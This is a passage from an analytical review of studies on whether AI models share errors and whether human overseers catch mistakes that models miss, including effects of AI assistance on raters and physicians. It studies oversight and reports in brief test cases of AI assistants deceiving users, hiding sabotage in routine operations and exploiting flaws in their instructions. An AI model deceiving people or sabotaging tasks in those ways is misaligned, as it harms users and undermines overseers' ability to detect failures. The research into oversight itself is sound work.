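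This is a reasonable estimate for people picked at random from the same pool, but not for a particular group, such as radiologists who trained at one hospital and learned the same bad habit. The human figures come from ten judges and the models' figures from nine. Nine people would be worth 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 independent votes, given the average correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 that the usual formula derives from the human figures. These are still well above the models' figures. But some of the human advantage may come from carelessness, since random slips lower the correlation between people's errors without making anyone's judgement more useful.

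### Thirty-two judges and the spread of human answers

Li and colleagues used the same three sources of sentences with 32 models, and measured how closely the panel matched the full spread of human answers. Suppose that 60 per cent of people choose one label, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent the third, while a panel of models divides 90, 10 and 0. The panel's error is the sum of the squared differences between the shares, which is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.14. One randomly chosen person's answer has an expected error of 0.54, because a single answer cannot reflect the split, and the average of m people's answers has an expected error of 0.54/m. The panel in this example therefore does as well as about 3.9 people (0.54/0.14).

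On average across all the items in each set, the 32 models matched 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues calculate that an unlimited number of similar models would reach only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

The same panel looks better on spectral diversity, which measures how many distinct patterns the models' departures from the human answers follow. The count ranges from one, if all the models depart from the human shares in the same way on the same items, to the number of models, if their departures are unrelated. By this measure the panel had as much variety as 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 randomly drawn human labels per item. These figures are higher because spectral diversity ignores how large the departures are and whether they cancel out when averaged. Adding a model that is badly wrong in an unusual way can therefore increase the panel's diversity while making its combined answer worse. The distributional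 error and the share of majority votes that are wrong are better measures for someone who wants accurate results from a panel.

### When people define the right answer

Both panel studies treat human answers as the standard, so their design favours people. If 70 of 100 readers misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the right answer. Their shared mistake then goes unrecorded, and models that all understood the sentence are counted as making the same mistake.

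Counting the majority's answer as right can greatly reduce the measured correlation between people's errors. When there are two options, it means no more than half the people can be wrong about any item. If people are wrong 20 per cent of the time on average, this alone keeps the correlation between two randomly chosen people's errors at or below 0.375, whatever misconceptions they share. The models' errors have no such limit, so Kohli's human figures cannot show that people share fewer mistakes than models do.

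The human standard also affects the comparison of models with each other. On the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's models missed, an average of 35 per cent of people had chosen the panel's answer, and on 22 of the items no answer had the support of half the people, so it is at least debatable whether the models were wrong. When Li and colleagues set the standard with five human labels per item instead of 100, the panel's spectral diversity on the first set fell from 4.2 to about 3.4, because chance variation in which five people are chosen shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

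Models also fail on the same problems in mathematics, where the right answer does not depend on a vote. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent.

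Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key by checking whether models contradict themselves. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with their opposites. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, since one of the statements is false. The method misses the error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as the correct ones.

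A test's answer key may contain errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong in *MMLU-Pro*, the set of exam questions behind the Hugging Face figures. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test. Such flaws distort the results more as models improve. Suppose that 2 per cent of a test's official answers are wrong and that good models give the true answer to those questions. Those questions would account for about one in 15 of the apparent errors of a model with an apparent error rate of 30 per cent, but two in five for a model with a rate of 5 per cent. All good models would share these apparent errors, which could explain part of the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

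### What a change of developer is worth

Several studies compare pairs of models from the same developer or family with pairs from different ones. The table shows the average correlation between the two models' errors.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
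| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Changing family lowers the correlation in every row, but never brings it close to zero. Grouping models by family also hides large differences between pairs. The most similar pair on Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Anthropic and Google, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking another model is still a stronger check than asking the same model again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model, and 0.59 when they came from different models. Whether the different models belonged to the same family made no detectable difference.

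A lower correlation may bring little practical benefit. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models assess claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell but the share rose, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

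share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both models accept the same 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. A buyer who chooses a less accurate checker because it comes from a different developer could easily end up with more undetected errors.

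### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

The 60 per cent agreement on HELM is well above the chance rate of one-third, but that rate assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong answers. If three-quarters of the models that err on each question chose one wrong answer, and an eighth chose each of the other two, two models that err independently would choose the same wrong answer 59 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, and that accurate models may therefore be more likely to choose them.

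Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of candidates from the difficulty of questions. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each question two numbers, d for how easy it is and a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

probability of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers applied the formula to each answer option separately, so that a tempting wrong option counts as a difficult item. They then checked whether models still agreed more than the formula predicted. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

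This does not settle the matter, because their method is least able to detect monoculture when the models are most alike. In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, which are one type of model, to predict people's incomes from census data. When they analysed these models alone, there seemed to be no excess agreement, although the models were built in almost the same way. The method had classified the cases that random forests get wrong as hard cases. The similarity became visible once the researchers added other types of model that succeeded on some of those cases. The same thing happened on HELM when they began with OpenAI's models alone and then added other developers' models.

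Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement between models. For example, sorting questions by exactly which models answered them correctly produces groups in which each model is always right or always wrong, leaving no agreement unexplained. These groups only restate the data, so the researchers advise choosing a baseline for theoretical reasons and reporting how the results change under other reasonable choices.

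Applying this advice, Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions about the two leaderboards. The Hugging Face models form two clusters that match who built the models and from what, rather than overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. They conclude that some monoculture exists there. The HELM models differ mainly in overall ability. The researchers leave this case open, because it could mean that the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are too alike for the method to find a difference.

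Kohli also measured an item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it, and found that this explained little of the gap between the panel and independent judges. It accounted for 6.8 per cent of the gap when the items were divided into three levels of disagreement, and 13.5 per cent with ten levels. If this kind of difficulty were all that linked the nine models, the average correlation between their errors would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.39. Even on the 179 items where at least four-fifths of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

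These results can both be right, because Jo and colleagues measured what is hard for models, while Kohli measured what divides people. A question that nearly everyone finds easy but nearly every model gets wrong counts as easy in Kohli's analysis but hard in Jo and colleagues'. A human checker would be most useful on such questions. A baseline that infers difficulty from the models' answers removes these questions from the count of shared errors, so the fact that monoculture nearly disappears on HELM is weak evidence against consulting people.

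But Kohli's figure probably understates the role of difficulty. Disagreement among people is a better sign of ambiguity than of difficulty, since people can all agree on the answer to a question that takes careful thought. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty is not a major reason why similarity rises with accuracy. Their finding concerns that trend and doesn't show how much of the overlap at any one time comes from difficulty.

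### Choosing a baseline for the decision at hand

Tieman and Markou (2026) offer another baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. This baseline shows which pairs are unusually alike, but it also subtracts mistakes that all 38 models tend to make, so a pair that scores zero may still fail together often. They found little variety among the 20 providers' models, and suspect that developers have converged on similar data and methods, and perhaps trained some models on the output of others.

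Different decisions call for different comparisons.

| Practical question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| How many errors will get past two systems? | No adjustment: count joint failures on a typical mix of cases |
| Is another developer's model a better checker than a second copy? | Joint failures of the mixed pair against those of the two copies |
| Do the models share a defect that developers could fix? | Difficulty measured without using the models' answers |
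| Which available model is least like the others? | Difficulty and tempting answers estimated from the other models |
| Would a person catch more than another model? | People and models on the same cases, with right answers that neither group supplied |

If a regulator suspects that developers all trained on the same faulty records, it should measure how hard each case is without using the models' answers. Otherwise, errors caused by those records may make some cases look hard.

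Comparisons between people's errors and models' errors are the hardest to find. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* comes close, because real events settle whether a forecast was right. The errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research on different questions, which matters because all forecasters' errors partly reflect what nobody could have foreseen. Two forecasters who give every event a 50 per cent chance have perfectly correlated errors, even if no better forecast was possible. Researchers would need people's forecasts on the same 568 questions to learn whether people would have erred differently from these models.

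## Whether people make different mistakes from AI systems

Premise 3 is that people's errors overlap less with AI errors than AI errors overlap with one another. In one of the largest tests of this premise, Shi and colleagues compared people with two models on tasks that people do when they oversee AI systems. The results support the premise for the people and models tested, but the people's errors were far from independent of the models' errors.

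### Committees of three people and two AI models

Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether an AI assistant had deceived someone, some whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others which statements about a culture were true. On the online platform Prolific, 416 crowd workers gave 35,613 judgements, some with AI help and some without. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

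Without help, the committees were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent, but often on different ones.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committee and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0 per cent of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of 13.0 per cent. Even so, the committee was right on more than a third of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time.

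Shi and colleagues compared the two models on 3,163 held-out questions to see whether another model would have done as well. The phi coefficient was 0.60 between the two models' errors and 0.41 between a committee's errors and a model's. These figures are close to the 0.6 and 0.4 in the earlier example, where adding a human to nine AI systems helped far more than adding a tenth system. The next table, calculated from their results, compares the two possible partners for Sonnet.

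| Second judge | Its own accuracy | Share of Sonnet's errors it got right | Questions both got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 64.9% | 24% | 25.1% |
| Committee of three people | 64.6% | 37% | 20.9% |

The people and Gemini had almost exactly the same overall accuracy, which makes the comparison fair, since even random guesses would correct some of Sonnet's errors. The people corrected more of those errors than Gemini did, both overall and on seven of the eight datasets. On all eight, they correctly answered some questions that both models got wrong.

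### Where people and models differ

Shi and colleagues also examined the questions on which the committee and Sonnet disagreed and one of them was right.

| Type of question | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot, unsafe task | 48 | 2 |
| Household robot, safe task | 1 | 15 |
| Report on insider trading, honest | 31 | 2 |
| Report on insider trading, deceptive | 0 | 4 |
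| Culture, Sonnet marked several statements true | 96 | 23 |
| Culture, Sonnet marked one statement true | 20 | 133 |

Some of these differences may come from people and Sonnet having different thresholds for refusing a task or alleging deception. People told the robot to refuse more often than Sonnet did, which was right for unsafe tasks and wrong for safe ones. Sonnet accused the trading assistant of deception more often than people did, and was usually wrong when they disagreed. An AI system with a stricter instruction about dangerous tasks might catch many of the 48 that Sonnet missed, but it would probably also refuse more safe tasks.

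On the cultural questions, Sonnet could mark any number of statements as true, but 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true statement. When Sonnet marked several, it was usually wrong, and people often corrected it. A program that asked Sonnet to reconsider whenever it marked more than one might correct some of these errors without a human.

Other differences seem to depend on experience. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 crowd workers with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources. When judging whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously, people were better at detecting social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. On factual questions, people did well when one web search would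 give the answer, and the model did better when the answer required several linked facts.

Because of these strengths, people had fewer errors to correct than in the later study. In the main test, which left out one dataset that the model had almost mastered, the people's majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent of the questions and the model's on 68.9 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so they corrected roughly three in ten of its errors. Xu and colleagues note that many of the questions the model got wrong were hard for people too. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, people scored 12.5 per cent and the model 19.3 per cent.

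Shi and colleagues then tested whether the patterns in this earlier study could predict when to consult a person. They turned the patterns into written rules and had GPT-5.4-mini read each question and choose between a human committee's answer and its own. Averaged over the eight datasets, this was about one percentage point less accurate than always using the model's answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules improved accuracy by about five points on questions about deception but reduced it by about seven on questions about culture. A workplace therefore cannot assume that people will help on the same kinds of cases where they helped elsewhere.

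### AI assistance and automatic routing

When models helped people answer, people's errors became more like the models' errors. In one method, Sonnet gave each rater up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Overall, committee accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. It rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on those Sonnet got wrong. As a result, the committee and Sonnet were both wrong on about 27.6 per cent of all questions, up from 22.0 per cent.

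In the second method, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On the cultural questions, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

In one conversation, an AI assistant answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included both this correct reading and the claim that the assistant was being truthful, and two of the three assisted raters chose the incorrect claim.

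Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The assistants also could not search the web, whereas the models in the main comparison could search it for questions about facts and culture. This may have contributed to a 26.3-point fall in committee accuracy on one set of factual questions under the first method. The next section discusses other experiments with assistance, which help to show how much of the loss comes from seeing an AI system's answer.

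If people answer without help, someone has to decide whether to use their answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tried to automate this choice, mostly with rules based on how confident the people and the models were. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they kept the rule that worked best on the test questions for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever was more accurate alone, the people or the model. Some combinations produced gains. With unassisted people and Sonnet, for example, the best rule raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0 to 68.0 per cent, while a perfect choice between their answers would have reached 79.1 per cent.

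Confidence was a poor guide to whose answer was right because Sonnet and the human committees were both often confidently wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for agreement within the human committees was 64 per cent, and chance would give 50 per cent. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 questions that people answered correctly, and the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer every time.

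### How far the comparison extends

The 12.7 per cent of questions that only people got right is not an estimate for AI systems in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues chose tests that models find hard. They considered more than 40 collections of questions and generally kept those on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent. They rejected one test of whether models exploit flaws in their instructions because the model scored 96 per cent. People could have corrected at most 4 per cent of the answers on that test. This selection may also have favoured questions that expose weaknesses that models share, which would raise the correlation between the two models.

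The raters were crowd workers, and experts' errors might overlap more or less with a model's. Experts know more, but they have also studied the same textbooks that models learn from. The correlation of 0.60 comes from a single pair of models, neither of which was its developer's strongest. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which is lower than the correlation between people and models here, but they were tested on a different task.

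The answer key also favoured people on some questions. For 800 of them, raters chose the better of two replies to a user, and the correct answer was the one that user had preferred. Neither the raters nor the models saw the earlier conversation, which may have influenced that preference.

The records also do not show whether the raters worked alone. The instructions for the robot tasks prohibited outside help, but those for most other tasks did not specify whether raters could search the web. If some raters asked a chatbot, their errors would resemble a model's, and the true difference between people and models would be larger than the measured one. If they used a search engine well, part of the measured difference would come from the search engine.

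### Physicians and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) examines expert errors using 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians, more than half of whom were still in training, gave 40,762 responses and could list one diagnosis or several. Five language models each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. The case writers had supplied the correct diagnoses, and licensed medical professionals had checked them.

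The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, most often as the first choice. Physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49 per cent of all cases, and the models named it in 31 to 51 per cent of those. Part of this difference may come from list length, since a physician who gave only one diagnosis had fewer chances to include the right one.

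Adding a single physician's answer improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Combining all five models with physicians also worked better than combining the models alone. To combine the answers, the researchers scored each diagnosis, giving more weight to diagnoses ranked higher on a list and to lists from more accurate physicians or models, and then added the scores.

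This method benefits especially from judges who make different mistakes. Medicine has tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so two judges can both be wrong without agreeing. Suppose two judges are both wrong in 30 per cent of cases. If they choose the same wrong diagnosis in half of these, they agree on a mistake in 15 per cent of all cases, compared with 3 per cent if they do so in only a tenth. At the lower rate, a third judge can more easily bring the right answer to the top. Zöller and colleagues found that, when both were wrong, two models chose the same first diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did.

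This study makes the comparison that premise 3 requires, using qualified people and several developers' models. But the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones may leave physicians fewer errors to correct. The platform's editors also chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded both routine and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains as an upper limit on what hospitals could expect.

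### Mistakes that people share with one another

People's mistakes can differ from those of AI systems and still resemble each other. People learn from the same teachers and newspapers, share cultural assumptions and often rely on the same information. The physicians show some signs of this. If their omissions had been independent, five physicians would all have left out the correct diagnosis in about 3 per cent of cases, but it was missing from the combined list of five physicians in 22 per cent. The combined list kept only the five highest-scoring diagnoses, which explains some of the difference, but some cases were probably also hard for physicians in general.

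In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in six collections of past decisions, covering skin cancer, faked videos, forecasts of world events and predictions of whether a defendant would be arrested again. In five of the six, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, after correcting for chance agreement. The difference was small for faked videos and very large in one of the forecasting collections. In the sixth, the rearrest predictions, people agreed slightly more with the machine than with each other.

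Mark Steyvers and colleagues, whom Berger and colleagues cite, reached a similar conclusion in 2022 in work on combining human and machine decisions. That work came before today's language models. Neither result fully tests premise 3, which requires a comparison between machines. A hospital that pairs one human reader with a model gains from having a different kind of judge, but these results suggest that a second human reader would often repeat the first one's mistakes.

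The six collections also show that combining people with a machine can be less accurate than using the machine alone, even when their errors differ. Berger and colleagues asked a second person to decide whenever the first person and the machine disagreed. In all six collections, this method was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, but less accurate than the machine alone.

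### Random scatter and shared bias

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish two kinds of error in their 2021 book *Noise*. Bias is an average error in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Noise includes differences between people, as when one judge is stricter than another, and differences within one person, who may decide differently when tired. Averaging several people's judgements reduces the noise but leaves any bias they all share.

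Suppose that several insurance assessors estimate the cost of a repair. They share a bias b, and each one's estimate also varies randomly with a standard deviation of s. If n assessors vary independently, the average squared error of their combined estimate is

b² + s²/n

For example, the assessors may all use an outdated price guide that makes their estimates £200 too high, and each may vary by £300. One assessor's typical error, the square root of the formula, is about £361. Averaging nine assessors reduces it to £224, but adding more could not bring it below £200. Replacing the guide, or consulting someone who uses a different one, would help more than adding assessors. If that person had no bias and their estimates also varied by £300, combining their estimate with the nine's average, at a weight of about 36 per cent, would reduce the typical error to £179.

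When only one assessor handles an owner's claim, there are no other assessments to average out the error. The typical error remains £361, even if another assessor in the same office would have erred in the opposite direction. A model that had learned the same £200 bias but always gave the same answer to the same claim would be more accurate for this owner than the assessor. Someone who applies to many employers may benefit from variation between the employers' managers, but a patient with one doctor or a defendant with one judge usually cannot try again.

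Data from Shi and colleagues show both individual and shared human errors. On one set of factual questions, a single rater was right 71 per cent of the time and a committee of three 80 per cent, so voting removed many individual mistakes. On the robot tasks, a single rater was right 83 per cent of the time and a committee 85 per cent. Three raters with independent errors would have reached about 92 per cent, which suggests that people misjudged many of the same tasks. Only 11 people rated the robot tasks without assistance, so the shared errors may reflect their particular habits.

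Across all the test questions, single raters were correct about 59 per cent of the time and committees 64.6 per cent. An organisation that replaces three raters with one should therefore not expect the results of the earlier comparison, where the committee was as accurate as Gemini.

Noise also lowers the correlation between a person's errors and a model's, so careless slips may explain part of the gap between 0.41 and 0.60, and part of the gap in Kohli's figures for human annotators. Noise cannot explain everything the human committees contributed, because they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did and were not noticeably less accurate than Gemini overall.

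### Herding by people and by AI agents

People also lose independence by copying each other. Economists call it herding when investors ignore their own information and follow the market. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), published by the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic laboratory herding experiments with language models as the traders. In the main experiment, originally run with financial professionals, traders took turns buying or selling an asset of unknown value. Each had a private clue about the value and could see the earlier trades.

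The AI traders copied less than people had. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), they followed their private clue in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for people. Up to 9 per cent of the AI decisions, and about 20 per cent of people's, were part of an information cascade, in which a trader makes the same choice whatever the private clue is.

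This behaviour changed when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit. The models began to copy earlier trades when doing so was profitable, although they still missed most of these opportunities. They also made more unprofitable copying trades. Other experiments suggest that models also copy information other than trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes work in which models repeated analysts' ratings that researchers had placed in their instructions. According to the survey, nobody has tested which behaviour is more common in live markets.

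These results weaken any general claim that people think independently while machines follow the crowd. But AI traders that don't copy each other can still act alike. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), markets of AI traders mostly avoided the price bubbles that people create in the same experiment, yet the AI traders ended with more similar wealth than human traders do. Suppose ten models each receive a different clue and use it. The market then benefits from all ten clues, whereas people who copied the first trader would use only that trader's clue. If all ten models instead misread the same news report in the same way, they will make the same bad trade without any copying.

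The best protection against correlated errors therefore depends on where traders get their information. Human traders may contribute more when they know things the models do not and decide before seeing what others have done. If they all follow the same price rise, replacing them with models that use their own information could make the market's errors less correlated.

### Human mistakes that models learn

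Models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may learn human mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that a model trained on medical writing may pick up the rules of thumb that mislead doctors. Hansen and Lee also found some human biases in their AI traders. If every model learned the same mistake from people, neither a person nor another developer's model would be likely to catch it.

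Several recent comparisons have found that models make some of the same errors as people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models everyday reasoning problems, such as working out what follows when someone turns on a stove. People and models often succeeded and failed on the same problems, and changing a single word sometimes affected both in the same way. The pattern was consistent across models, so when these people shared an error with one model, they often shared it with many.

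In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), people and models also made similar kinds of errors in similar proportions, but the order of the information had a weaker and less consistent effect on the models. This similarity does not show that they failed on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues give the example of anchoring, or relying too much on a first impression. A doctor may do this because of a patient seen that morning, and a model because of the order of facts in its instructions, so they may misjudge different patients.

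Comparisons of whole tasks have the same limitation. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on tasks such as judging the similarity of texts, and found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. So people and models tended to find the same tasks hard, but they could still have failed on different items within each task.

Question-by-question comparisons of people and models give mixed results. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67 per cent of people answered correctly with "lantern", while OpenAI's GPT-4o often answered "torch". In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong. Its errors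 differed from people's largely because it solved puzzles they could not, and on those puzzles it made no errors for people to correct.

An organisation that wants to rely on premise 3 therefore has to compare its own people and models on its own cases. Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals record each doctor's diagnosis before showing the doctor the model's, then count how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong on 9.5 per cent, the model on 7.5 per cent and both on 1.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71 per cent, about half as many.

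Such a comparison needs many cases to give a clear answer. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the doctor are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and they require enough cases to rule out a higher figure with reasonable confidence. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass this test only 3 per cent of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count for a language model and doctors working without its help.

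## Whether human judgement stays independent when people use AI

Most of the evidence for premise 3 comes from people who answered without seeing an AI system's answer. At work, people increasingly see it first, and premise 4 is that their errors still overlap less with AI errors than AI errors overlap with one another. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, raters who had AI help missed more of the questions that the model missed, which is a reason to doubt premise 4. People can lose their independence within a single decision, over years as their skills fade, or across a population when many people consult the same few models.

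### Accepting the answer and counting evidence twice

Automation bias can stop people from gathering the evidence that should lead them to reject a machine's answer. A doctor who reads "normal" on a screen may listen to the heart less carefully and miss a murmur that contradicts the screen. The answer on the screen can also anchor the doctor's own judgement.

People can lose independence even when they take their own evidence seriously. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which people treat AI advice as new evidence although it rests partly on what they already know. Suppose that half the patients with a certain symptom have a disease, and that a suspicious scan raises the probability to 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. An AI system reads the same scan and also reports 75 per cent, which gives the doctor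 no new information. A doctor who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again to get 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If a risky operation makes sense only above 80 per cent, the doctor will operate on every patient with a suspicious scan, although a quarter of them do not have the disease.

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of AI advice = value of the information the AI adds − loss from combining it badly

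The information that AI advice adds cannot have negative value, because someone who combined evidence perfectly would ignore useless advice. Advice does harm when a person loses more by combining it badly than the added information is worth. In the model, whether this happens depends on how capable the AI is and on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

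| Overlap | Who decides best as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | The person with AI advice, then the AI alone |
| Intermediate | The person alone, then the person with AI advice, then the AI alone |
| High | The person alone, then the AI alone |

With intermediate overlap, a weak AI system makes people's decisions worse even though its advice contains some new information. The AI alone eventually performs best in every row, but only under the assumption that AI keeps improving while people keep counting the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues also show that if an AI system draws on a fixed pool of sources, the overlap barely changes as the system improves. A hospital therefore cannot expect a better AI system to solve the problem if the system and the doctor still read the same records.

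This is a theory, but its main assumption has some experimental support. Amin and colleagues cite Enke and Zimmermann, who found that people neglect correlation when they combine sources, and a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances. Neglecting correlation is especially harmful when the shared evidence is misleading, because the doctor and the AI system then make the same error and the doctor takes their agreement as confirmation.

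### Forty-eight people and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI system stops working. They call their 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still working under supervision. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system, which the researchers said had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier testing, gave a recommendation for every recording.

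The researchers had in fact edited the recommendations by hand so that they were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before they get advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people reject bad recommendations.

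Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent on the first ten recordings to 58 per cent on the last ten. The AI's last ten recommendations were all wrong, so participants rejected bad advice 58 per cent of the time. However, from the second set onwards, they did worse with the AI than people did without it. On the first ten recordings, they did worse than the AI alone because they sometimes rejected good advice.

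Answering before seeing the advice did not improve accuracy. On the last ten recordings, people who had answered first were right 52 per cent of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65 per cent for those who had seen the advice at the start. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the standard error of this difference is about seven percentage points, so the result is only weak evidence that answering first lowers accuracy.

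The first answers stayed about equally accurate in all four sets. These people still had an independent judgement, but they gave it up after seeing the recommendation. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the experiment even though their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

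Automation bias may explain part of this, but deferring to the AI was also reasonable given what participants had heard about it. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and believes that an AI system is right 96 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the AI is right (0.96 × 0.2 to 0.04 × 0.8). Forming a view first does not change these odds. To justify overruling the AI, the doctor needs some reason to doubt the 96 per cent figure, and the procedure included no feedback on which answers had been right.

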